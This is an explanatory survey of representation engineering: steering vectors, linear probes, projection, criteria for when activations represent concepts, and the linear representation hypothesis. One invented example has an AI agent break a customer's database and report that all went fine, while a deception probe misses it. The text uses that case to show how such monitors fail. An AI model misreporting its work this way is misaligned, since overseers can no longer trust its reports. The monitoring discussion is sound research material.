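# Representation engineering and the semantic meaning of activation transformations in language models

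## Activations, steering vectors and probes

Representation engineering is a family of methods for detecting and changing what a language model does by working on the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. To make a chatbot answer more honestly, a researcher could reword the prompt or train the model further, which changes its weights, the numbers that are set during training and fixed afterwards. Representation engineering mostly leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged. The researcher looks for a pattern in the internal numbers that goes along with honesty, then either monitors that pattern or adds more of it. Both uses assume that the pattern represents honesty and not something that tends to accompany it. Whether anyone can know this is a much harder question than how the methods work, since they are mostly school algebra on very long lists of numbers.

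### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each one. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position separately. Each module computes an update and adds it to the numbers it received. After the last layer, the model turns the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

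An *activation* is this list at one layer and one token position. With h_ℓ for the activation after layer ℓ, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the activation once the attention module has added its share. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, and it hides the fact that the attention term also draws on other positions.) Follow the sum back to the start, and the activation after layer 20 turns out to be the token's starting list plus everything that twenty attention modules and twenty MLPs have added to it.

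Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers pass information through it. That makes it a convenient place to intervene. If a researcher changes the stream after layer 15, every later layer works from the changed version.

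Each activation in GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model used in much of the early steering work, is a list of 1,600 numbers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives a length of 2,880 for both models. Since gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, a text of 1,000 tokens produces 36,000 activations, containing just over 100 million numbers in total.

A pair of numbers fixes a point on graph paper, and three numbers fix a point in a room. Nobody can picture 2,880 dimensions, but the formulas for distance, angle and average carry over unchanged, so researchers treat an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions. There is a better reason for this than convenience. As Elhage and colleagues explain, each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, which means through weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, and a weighted sum measures how far a point lies along some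 direction. The single coordinates have no such standing. One could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. So it makes little sense to ask what the 1,417th number means, and rather more sense to ask about directions. (The linear representation hypothesis, that concepts *are* directions, is a further and stronger claim.)

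Some recent models have more than one stream. DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026) has 61 layers and four parallel streams, which it remixes at every layer. Each stream, like the input to each layer, has 7,168 numbers per position, so the four streams hold 28,672 in total. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) notes that most interpretability techniques assume one stream and do not transfer directly to such models. Researchers developed the operations below for single-stream models.

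### Where representation engineering came from

Researchers were doing arithmetic on the meanings of words before transformers existed. They used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In the best-known example, retold by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces activation engineering back to this work and to early linear probes, but points out that activations are harder to interpret. A researcher can convert a word vector back into a word, whereas an activation from a middle layer still goes through many nonlinear steps before the model produces a word, so its meaning can't be looked up directly.

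*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, August 2023) showed that a model can be steered with a vector computed from just two prompts. Earlier researchers had searched for each steering vector with a separate run of gradient descent, a gradual numerical optimisation. Turner and colleagues ran "Love" and "Hate" through the model, padded to the same number of tokens, recorded the activations at one chosen layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They then ran the user's prompt as far as that layer, added the difference, multiplied by a strength coefficient, to the prompt's activations, and let the model continue. Given the prompt "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

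They also made a vector from the word "weddings" and a blank prompt. At layer 6 of GPT-2-XL, where steering worked best, more than 90 per cent of the steered completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2 per cent without steering. Steering worked less well at later layers.

Two months later, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name. The paper proposed working from the top down, looking for concepts such as honesty, power-seeking and emotion in patterns across whole activations, instead of explaining a network neuron by neuron and connection by connection. It divided the work into *reading* (locating a concept in the activations and detecting it in new texts) and *control* (changing the activations to change the model's behavior).

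The basic reading method in *Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* starts with a prompt that asks how much of some concept a text contains. The method records the activation at the last token for each of a set of texts (the paper reports that between 5 and 128 is usually enough) and takes differences between pairs of activations. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the "reading vector". The score of a new text is the dot product of its activation with that vector.

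Zou and colleagues tested a truthfulness vector on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9 per cent of the time under the standard scoring, which uses the probability the model gives each answer. Using the vector to pick the answer raised this to between 65.9 and 69.8 per cent, depending on the texts used to compute the vector. So the activations held usable information about which answers were correct that the model's answer probabilities did not reflect.

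Zou and colleagues note that the accurate predictions in this reading result show only a correlation between a direction and a concept. To show that the direction has a causal role, one has to strengthen or weaken it and see the behaviour change. A fall in performance when the direction is removed is evidence that the model needs it, and a recovery when it is put back after complete removal is evidence that it is sufficient. Zou and colleagues also state that what works for reading may not work for control.

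People often use the same direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes the reading vector of Zou and colleagues as a classifier when activations are projected onto it and a means of control when it is added or subtracted. Barez and colleagues define a "feature" as a geometric structure in activation space that must be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

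### The basic operations

This part covers *transformations*, which are rules that turn an activation into another activation or into a score. An activation is *natural* if the model produces it by itself when it reads text, and *altered* if a researcher changes it before the model continues computing.

**Difference in means.** Collect texts that have the concept and texts that lack it, record their activations at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other:

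v = mean(activations with the concept) − mean(activations without it)

The result is the usual *steering vector*. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) gives the same formula for a set of prompts that show the behaviour to elicit and a set that show the behaviour to suppress. It adds that researchers typically choose the layer by testing different layers on held-out data. The texts are often *contrast pairs*, such as a question with a truthful and an untruthful answer. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) review more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They prefer pairs when available, because subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share. Averaging over many pairs gives better vectors than using a single pair like "Love" and "Hate".

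**Addition.** To steer, replace the activation h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Wehner and colleagues find this to be the most popular way of steering. The same vector goes in whatever the text is about, so a text that already has plenty of the concept gets pushed as hard as one that has none.

**Projection.** To take a direction out of an activation, subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

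h − ((h·v) / (v·v)) v

The fraction is the multiple of v that gives the component of h along v, and the formula subtracts that component from h. The result is at right angles to v, so its dot product with v is zero for every text.

**Affine maps.** Both of these are special cases of

Wh + b

where W is a matrix, which can stretch, rotate or flatten the space, and b is a fixed vector, which shifts it. With W as the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and b = αv, the map is addition. With b = 0 and a W that flattens the space along v, it is projection.

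People had already settled on plain addition when *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) gave a reason to prefer it to other affine maps. The paper considered all affine maps that act on the activations of one class (toxic texts, say) and bring their mean onto the mean of the other class. It proved that, of these maps, a shift by the difference in means moves the activations least, in average squared distance. Matching the spread of the two groups as well generally requires a matrix W other than the identity.

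The proof requires that the map of Singh and colleagues leave an activation unchanged if it already belongs to the target class, a condition that everyday steering does not meet. The proof also concerns the smallest change that makes the averages of two groups of activations equal, and "sentiment" or "toxicity" is only a label for those groups.

**Linear probes.** A probe changes nothing. It computes a weighted sum of the coordinates and compares it with a threshold:

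concept present if w·h > t

A researcher can fit w and t to activations with known labels, or skip the fitting by using v for w and setting the threshold halfway between the two averages. A researcher can also use the weights of a fitted probe as a steering vector.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. Two texts with positive sentiment have activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two texts with negative sentiment have (1, 1) and (0, 2).

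The positive average is (2.5, 1.5) and the negative average is (0.5, 1.5). Their difference is the steering vector, v = (2, 0). The averages differ only in the first coordinate, so a natural probe uses only that coordinate. With a threshold of 1.5, halfway between the averages in that coordinate, the probe classifies all four texts correctly. Adding v to the negative points happens to give exactly the two positive points, moving (1, 1) to (3, 1) and (0, 2) to (2, 2).

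Now take a new text with its activation at (1, 3). Its first coordinate is 1, below the threshold, so the probe classes it as negative. Adding v at full strength gives

(1, 3) + (2, 0) = (3, 3)

and the probe now classes it as positive. Half strength would have been enough, since (2, 3) is already over the line.

Projection goes less smoothly. The dot product of (1, 3) with (2, 0) is 2, and that of (2, 0) with itself is 4, so half a copy of v has to go:

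(1, 3) − ½ (2, 0) = (0, 3)

After its sentiment is removed by projection, the probe classes the new text as negative by a wider margin than before. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, which is the value for the most negative of the four original texts, not a neutral value. The removal is complete in the sense that no probe could now tell the original positive and negative texts apart, because both pairs land on (0, 1) and (0, 2). But the old probe, and any later layer that worked like it, would treat all four as negative. An affine map that sets the first coordinate to zero and then adds (1.5, 0) avoids this and sends the new text to (1.5, 3), which is on the threshold.

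Singh and colleagues similarly worry that erasing toxicity from a real model's activations may leave the model unable to tell toxic text from harmless text, and that it could then produce more toxic text.

So far, the only basis for calling (2, 0) "sentiment" is that somebody sorted four texts into positive and negative groups, which isn't enough to justify the name. If the positive texts were also longer, the same subtraction would give the same (2, 0), and "length" would fit it just as well. The four points also fit more than one probe. A probe that adds the two coordinates and puts the threshold at 3 sorts them correctly too, with a wider gap between the groups, but it classifies (1, 3) as positive even before steering. We also can't tell from the arithmetic what the model's later layers would do with (3, 3), a point that none of the four texts produced.

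## Why a change to an activation has to carry a known meaning

Adding (2, 0) to the toy activation (1, 3) moved it across the probe's threshold. It is a separate claim that the model's later layers now treat the text as "more positive". People who work on steering often express this claim by saying that a good intervention preserves meaning. That phrase covers at least three different requirements, and a method can meet one while failing another.

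### Three senses of preserving meaning

The commonest demand is to *change one concept and leave the rest alone*. Take the sentence "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where a model has to fill in the verb. An intervention that makes the subject plural should turn "locks" into "lock" without disturbing whatever the activation encodes about "keys". Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, put numbers on this for BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained separate probes, which played no part in making the change, to read whether each noun is singular or plural. With δ for the distance between two probability distributions (for a two-way property, just the difference between two probabilities), their measures are

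completeness = 1 − δ(target reading after the change, intended reading)

selectivity = 1 − δ(other reading before, other reading after) / m

where m is the largest value the second distance could take. Suppose that after the change the probe gives "plural subject" a probability of 0.9, when it should be 1. Completeness is 0.9. If the reading for "keys" meanwhile falls from 0.8 plural to 0.6, then m is 0.8 and selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. The harmonic mean of the two, here about 0.82, is the intervention's reliability.

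Every method that Canby and colleagues tried traded off completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. Methods that switched the subject between singular and plural did much better than methods that tried to erase grammatical number. This was a simple test with only two properties to keep apart, whereas nobody has a list of everything that should stay the same when a researcher steers a chatbot.

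A transformation can also be required to change coordinates without changing content. Rotating the whole space together with the matrices that read it does this, and leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick that illustrates a similar point with prompts. A GPT model saw sixty colour names with their RGB codes (amounts of red, green and blue) and then had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time. When the experimenters rotated the codes, which gave each name an unfamiliar code but preserved the relations between codes, the figure was 36 per cent. With randomly shuffled codes it was 13 per cent. So the relations between points can carry content even when every point has moved. Steering differs because it has to change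 some of the content while the later layers that read the activation stay unchanged.

Finally, one might want to *translate an activation into another medium without loss*, usually into text. This is possible in the sense that one can recover the prompt from the activation. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) builds on a proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. But recovering the prompt "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" doesn't show whether the model linked "it" to the trophy or to the suitcase.

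In *Intervention Lens*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024) translate altered vectors into text, although there may be no original text to recover. They encoded short biographies as vectors, moved the vectors from "male" to "female" with the affine map of Singh and colleagues, which matches both the mean and the spread of the target group, and trained a second model to turn the results back into text. Annotators took 86 per cent of the originally male biographies to be about women after the change, against 10 per cent before. Details other than gender changed too. The biography of a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax had mentioned "a variety of different issues", but the new version described a Ms. Wax whose practice areas included family law. The intervention can't be assumed to be the only cause, because the decoder rewrites biographies somewhat even when nobody has altered their vectors.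 Across the whole set, though, Avitan and colleagues found that the male versions favoured words to do with professional life, so changing the gender also changed some of the content that usually goes with it.

### What steering has to achieve

For steering, the demand to change one concept and leave the rest alone has a fairly simple formal version. Let x be a text and x′ the same text with only the concept changed. Let h(x) be the activations at the layer where the researcher intervenes, T the transformation, and F the rest of the model, from that layer to the probabilities for the next token. Then

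F(T(h(x))) ≈ F(h(x′))

should hold for every x on which anyone plans to use T. If x is a hotel review that calls the breakfast dreadful, x′ is the same review with a delightful breakfast. A model steered towards positive sentiment on x should go on as it would have gone on after x′, which includes still writing about breakfast at that hotel.

It is tempting to ask for more, namely

T(h(x)) = h(x′)

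so that the altered activations are the very ones that the rewritten text would have produced. If h covers all token positions, this guarantees the right output, since the later layers receive identical input. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose that a positive rewrite of the toy text has its activation at (3, 1), and that the later layers read only the first coordinate. Steering gave (3, 3), which is the wrong point and leads to the right output.

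Equality is also more than steering can deliver. There are only finitely many prompts of a given maximum length, so natural activations are scattered points with gaps between them. Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a difference-in-means vector almost surely lands in a gap. Even a vector chosen to hit one natural activation exactly almost surely misses at the next token. (The theorem counts a miss by a billionth as a miss, so by itself it says nothing about how far off steering lands.)

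In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far the two demands can diverge. They gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. For x they shuffled the answers among the examples, and x′ was the same prompt with the answers correctly paired. They defined the full possible gain towards the right answer as the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into the shuffled one at the last token, at a given layer and all later ones. Adding a steering vector built from correct prompts at that layer alone recovered 54 per cent of this gain in a Qwen model on a past-tense task and 82 per cent in a Llama model on the Spanish task.

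The vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations at that point. When shortened to that typical length, they had almost no effect. Copying in the correct prompt's activation at that layer also had almost no effect (1.4 and −1.5 per cent), because the copy covered only the last token and later layers still used the shuffled examples at earlier positions. So matching the correct prompt's activation at one position is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right output. Shih and colleagues picked one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so their results show that this can happen but not how often it does.

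The ≈ sign needs care once a model writes more than one token, because the model picks tokens partly at random and two runs can differ without any intervention. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) treats each pick as the candidate with the highest score after random noise is added to all the scores. Its method infers noise that could have produced a finished text, then runs the altered model with that same noise, so any difference in the new text is due to the intervention. Even with the noise fixed, common interventions had considerable side effects, and some that targeted gender also changed completions unrelated to gender.

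A steering vector can pass a test without having the meaning its name suggests. Suppose a bank wants its assistant to be more candid about loans. Its engineers collect candid and evasive answers about loans with hidden charges, subtract the average activation for the evasive answers from the average for the candid ones, and add the result at a middle layer. On 200 held-out questions, the assistant now mentions the charge 95 per cent of the time, up from 40, and the engineers name the vector "candour". Then a customer asks about a loan that has no early repayment charge, and the steered assistant warns of one. All the candid answers in the data had mentioned a charge, and the vector added a tendency to mention charges. F(T(h(x))) was close to F(h(x′)) on the 200 test questions because a candid answer to any of them would mention a charge.

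### What detection has to achieve

A detector doesn't change the activation, so there is no altered output to compare. Instead, its readout r should follow the concept when the concept's usual correlates are absent. If two texts x and x′ differ only in the concept, r(h(x)) and r(h(x′)) should fall on opposite sides of the threshold. They should fall on the same side if the texts differ only in something that tends to accompany the concept.

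In the best-known failure, from image recognition, networks may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). If every wolf in the training set stands in snow and every husky on grass, "wolf" and "snow" fit equally well, as "sentiment" and "length" could in the toy example, and no test set drawn from the same collection of images will distinguish them.

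As a second invented case, suppose a company wants to monitor an AI agent for deception. It records 400 conversations, half of them with an instruction to mislead the user, and trains a probe that classifies 99 per cent of held-out conversations correctly. In use, the agent breaks a customer's database and reports that everything went fine. Nobody instructed it to mislead, and the probe's score stays low. When a novelist asks for help with a con man's dialogue, which resembles an instruction to deceive but involves no deception, the score rises sharply. The probe has been detecting instructions to deceive, which always accompanied deception in the recorded conversations. The 99 per cent figure was accurate for conversations like the recorded ones, but the company is worse off than it would be with no monitor, because people have stopped checking the agent's reports.

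### Harding's criteria and Yetman's objection

When does an activation represent a concept, as opposed to merely varying with it? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns them into tests. For a pattern of activations to represent a property on some task:

- **Information.** The activations bear information about the property.
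- **Use.** The model uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** It must be possible, at least in principle, for an activation to get the property wrong.

Harding offers these as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. For *information*, she asks for a probe that predicts the property well on new inputs. The justification comes from information theory. With Z for the property and H for uncertainty, the information that activations carry about Z is

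I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

or how much less uncertain Z is once one knows the activation. A probe's average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, can't fall below H(Z | h), so a low error guarantees a certain amount of information.

Testing for *use* requires an intervention. The researcher alters the activation so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while the readings of probes for other properties stay roughly unchanged. If the model uses the information, its output should then get worse "in an expected way". For example, suppose a model continuing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. Removing the information about grammatical number should bring each to about 50 per cent. If the model instead gave "was" 99 per cent, its performance might well fall, but this would not be evidence that it had been using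 grammatical number.

Harding illustrates *misrepresentation* with an imagined case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and somebody explains the error by saying that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher can test this explanation by moving the activation towards "noun" while leaving other properties unchanged. If the sentence then gets a better grammaticality score, the explanation gains support.

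Other authors largely agree on the first two conditions. Freiesleben requires that part of a model respond to a concept and that removing or changing that part alter the concept's role in predictions. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Representation with a Capital 'r'*, reserve the capitalised term for encodings that the system uses, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes forming a representation from using it. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, show why carrying information isn't enough, using Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves, learn the rules during its own training and compute the board state itself,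 even if the model didn't track the board, and only an intervention can rule that out.

Yetman rejects Harding's third criterion, misrepresentation. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a model's failures, as correct representation helps explain its successes. Yetman replies that neither explains anything on its own. Someone who holds a correct map of Toronto upside down will get lost every time, while someone whose map is wrong about everything except the highways will do fine if they stay on the highways. He adds that knowledge is a representational state that can't be false. He keeps the information criterion but also requires that the system can exploit the information, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the internal state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. He also objects that Harding ties representation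 to a single task, when a map should help explain trips between any two points in the city. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which sets conditions for beliefs, also treats the misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes.

The map examples show that success and failure depend on how a system uses a representation, but not that something could be a representation without being able to be wrong. The bad map of Toronto is wrong about most streets, so it passes Harding's third test. The point about knowledge is more direct, but Harding's account covers only internal components, not states of a whole person such as knowing. The criterion is also useful for detection and steering. Without it, there would be no difference between an activation that encodes "this review is positive" and the review being positive, yet a model that misreads a sarcastic review can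 encode "this review is positive" when the review is negative.

The steering requirement also has a problem with inputs the model may misread, such as sarcasm. Harding points out that copying in activations from a second input presupposes that the model has represented that input correctly. The standard F(h(x′)) makes the same assumption, so if the model misreads x′, a perfect T will reproduce the misreading. Harding also allows that when two properties nearly always occur together, there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent. In that case, "x with only the concept changed" does not pick out a single input either.

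### Can control do without meaning?

An engineer might see little need to know what a change to an activation means. Barez and colleagues define a steering vector by its effect on a model's outputs, not by its meaning. The engineer could therefore test the vector on several thousand held-out prompts, measure the target behaviour, fluency, factual accuracy and anything else that matters, and use the vector if the results are good. Fine-tuning can change billions of weights, and developers release fine-tuned models without knowing what each change means. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts.

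The formal requirement also seems to support the engineer's view. F(T(h(x))) and F(h(x′)) are both outputs, so one can compare them without deciding what T(h(x)) means. The oversized vectors of Shih and colleagues didn't recreate the natural activation, but they mostly worked for anyone who only wanted the Spanish words. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) observe that most deep learning research already works this way, and compare it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied stimulus and response but not mental states.

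This is a good argument for inputs that resemble the tested ones. But the requirement covers every input the vector will be used on, and we can't tell from measured effects alone what will happen on inputs unlike those tested. To expect an effect to carry over, we need some idea of what produced it. We can predict what the bank's assistant will do with a loan that has no charges if we know that the vector adds candour, but not if we know only that it raised the disclosure rate on 200 questions. The measurements also don't identify a single vector, since quite different vectors can have the same effects on the tested inputs. In the Qwen model used by Shih and colleagues, three other directions of the same length did at least as well as the intended vector.

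Steering can fail on some of the tested inputs even when its average effect is as intended. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier findings that spurious biases contribute substantially to steering's effect on individual inputs, and that for some concepts the steering vector produces the opposite of the intended behaviour.

In one experiment, Shih and colleagues changed which output label stood for which answer while keeping the underlying task the same. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering vector's effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed with the old literal label. So the vector wasn't adding anything like "give the correct answer", although the results on the original prompts had suggested it might be.

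In another experiment, the researchers had a good idea of what an activation meant. They fine-tuned a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then altered the activation at the written state so that it encoded the opposite bit, and left the visible text unchanged. If the activation represented the current state, the model should apply the next move to the altered state and give the result required by the rules of the task. It did so 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, against about 2 per cent for comparable changes in unrelated directions. When they substituted a different next move, the answer changed accordingly. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of how a model's internal states correspond to the steps of a known procedure,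 generalises this kind of test. The task was artificial, and the fine-tuning had taught the model to write its states out, so we shouldn't expect a concept like "candour" to be represented as clearly. But here, knowing what the activation meant let the researchers predict what the model would do after a move they hadn't yet tried.

Relabelled tasks and loans without charges should go into the test set, as the engineer can argue, but somebody has to think of them first by guessing what else the vector might carry. A few thousand ordinary prompts are probably enough to test a vector that makes a chatbot more cheerful. It is harder to test a vector that is supposed to keep a model honest when it could deceive people without getting caught, because the situations that matter most are the hardest to stage.

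## The view that a concept is a direction

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept is a direction in activation space. This is the simplest account of what an activation means, and it is the basis for most steering vectors and probes. If positive sentiment is a direction, then making a text more positive means moving its activation some distance in that direction, whatever the text is about. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe representation engineering as built on this hypothesis.

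The hypothesis has stronger and weaker versions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* credits *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, with popularising the name. In that paper, the hypothesis was that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. This is false if it means every feature, since some models place the days of the week around a circle. It is true of some features, but that gives no reason to trust any particular vector. A useful version has to specify which concepts it covers and what follows when one of them is a direction.

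### Concepts as pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, supplied such a version. It concerns the last step of a model's computation, where the model compares the final activation λ(x) for a text x with a stored vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The model gives a token a higher probability when the dot product of the token's vector and the context's vector is larger. Park and colleagues define a concept as anything about the output that can change while the rest stays fixed. They identify a concept by its counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, these include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can change independently of the other. Sex and language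 are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not separable, because a word can't be switched to French and Russian at once.

Before this paper, people had used "linear representation" for three different claims:

- *Subspace.* The difference between the two word vectors points the same way for every pair, so that γ("queen") − γ("king") is parallel to γ("woman") − γ("man").
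- *Measurement.* A linear probe on λ(x) gives the log-odds of one word of a pair over the other.
- *Intervention.* Adding a suitable vector to λ(x) makes the concept more likely and leaves the probabilities of all separable concepts unchanged.

A toy vocabulary in two dimensions shows how the claims connect. Let "king" have the vector (0, 0), "queen" (2, 0), "roi" (1, 3) and "reine" (3, 3). Going from male to female adds (2, 0) in both languages, and going from English to French adds (1, 3) for both sexes, so the subspace claim holds for both concepts.

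Measurement follows from the formula for P. Dividing one probability by another cancels everything except the two words' own terms, which leaves

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·(2, 0)

With λ = (−1, −1), the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −2, so "king" is about seven times as likely as "queen". The log-odds of "roi" over "king" are λ·(1, 3) = −4.

Suppose we intervene by adding the difference (2, 0) itself. The log-odds of "queen" over "king" rise by 4, as intended. But the log-odds of "roi" over "king" also rise by 2, because (2, 0)·(1, 3) = 2, which multiplies the odds of the French word over the English one by about seven. Adding (2, −2/3) instead still raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but changes those of "roi" over "king" by 2 − 2 = 0. So the vector used to read off sex and the vector that changes only sex point in different directions, even in a perfectly linear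 model.

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) states the intervention claim as two conditions on a vector v. Adding v at any positive strength must raise the probability of the concept, and it must leave the probability of each separable concept unchanged. Both conditions must hold for every activation, and therefore in every context.

### The causal inner product

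Finding (2, −2/3) was easy because the toy example has only one other concept to leave unchanged. Llama 2's final activations have 4,096 dimensions, and nobody can list 4,096 separable concepts and measure a direction for each. Park and colleagues avoid having to do this by changing how they measure angles.

The ordinary dot product of the two toy directions is 2, so they are not at right angles. There are other inner products, of the form

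⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb

where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive squared length. Park and colleagues call an inner product *causal* if it makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular. They then prove that, given enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept's readout direction by M turns it into the steering direction. What looked like two directions for one concept are then one direction in two sets of coordinates.

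To estimate M, Park and colleagues assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value on one concept gives no information about its value on a separable one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a woman. Under this assumption, one valid choice for M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. For the four toy words, that inverse has rows (1, −1/3) and (−1/3, 5/9). Multiplying it by (2, 0) gives (2, −2/3), the clean steering vector, and nobody has to specify which concepts to protect. The choice of M isn't unique, because the assumptions leave as many free scale factors as there are dimensions. Park and colleagues set them all to one because they had no principle for choosing other values.

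They tested the scheme on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with 27 concepts, most of them grammatical (verb forms, plurals, comparatives), plus a few such as country⇒capital and French⇒Spanish. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs. For every concept except thing⇒part (as in "bus" and "seats"), the difference between the vectors of a held-out pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs far better than the differences for random word pairs did. The French⇒Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, which were not used to compute it. The male⇒female direction did not separate them.

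The steering test used 15 texts that call for "king" as the next word. Adding the male⇒female steering vector raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change that of the capitalised "King" relative to "king". After "Long live the", the strongest steering made "queen" the most likely next word and removed "king" from the top five.

Park and colleagues also report that most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) that such right angles appear practically everywhere, including where they shouldn't. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, and rescaling by the covariance can push unrelated vectors even closer to a right angle. Related concepts,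 such as English⇒French and French⇒German, were less perpendicular. But both of these directions are differences that include French word vectors, and two differences that share a term tend to have a non-zero inner product whatever the vectors mean. The steering results are stronger evidence, because random directions would not change "king" to "queen" while preserving capitalization.

### How far the theorems reach

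Why would training arrange word vectors so neatly? Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, model language as a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts that together determine the next token. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of them (royalty) and leaves others open (sex). Suppose the model has learned the correct odds, and the odds of male to female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then for the activation f of any context that leaves sex open,

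f·(γ("king") − γ("queen")) = f·(γ("man") − γ("woman"))

since both sides equal the same log-odds. Two vectors that have equal dot products with all of these activations can differ only in directions that none of the activations use. Apart from those directions, the differences are the same vector.

Real text doesn't have equal odds, since a king is more likely to be male than a nurse is. Jiang and colleagues therefore add an argument about gradient descent. They prove that, in a simplified part of the training problem with the context activations held fixed, training turns the differences for a concept towards a single direction. Linear structure also appeared in simulations where they generated the dependencies between concepts at random.

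These proofs concern only the final activation. The model takes dot products with that activation and converts them to probabilities, so log-odds are linear in it. A vector added in a middle layer still has to pass through attention modules and MLPs, and the theorems of Park, Jiang and their colleagues don't cover those steps. But people mostly steer in middle layers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* lists several experiments in which linear probes and steering worked best there, in one case at the 15th of 28 layers, and calls the mismatch with the theory an open problem.

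The survey also offers a way to connect measurement and intervention at any layer. If h·v is the score for a concept, then adding αv to h raises the score by α times the squared length of v. This holds for any v, including a random one. It guarantees that a probe built from v will detect the addition of v, but it doesn't show how the addition affects later layers.

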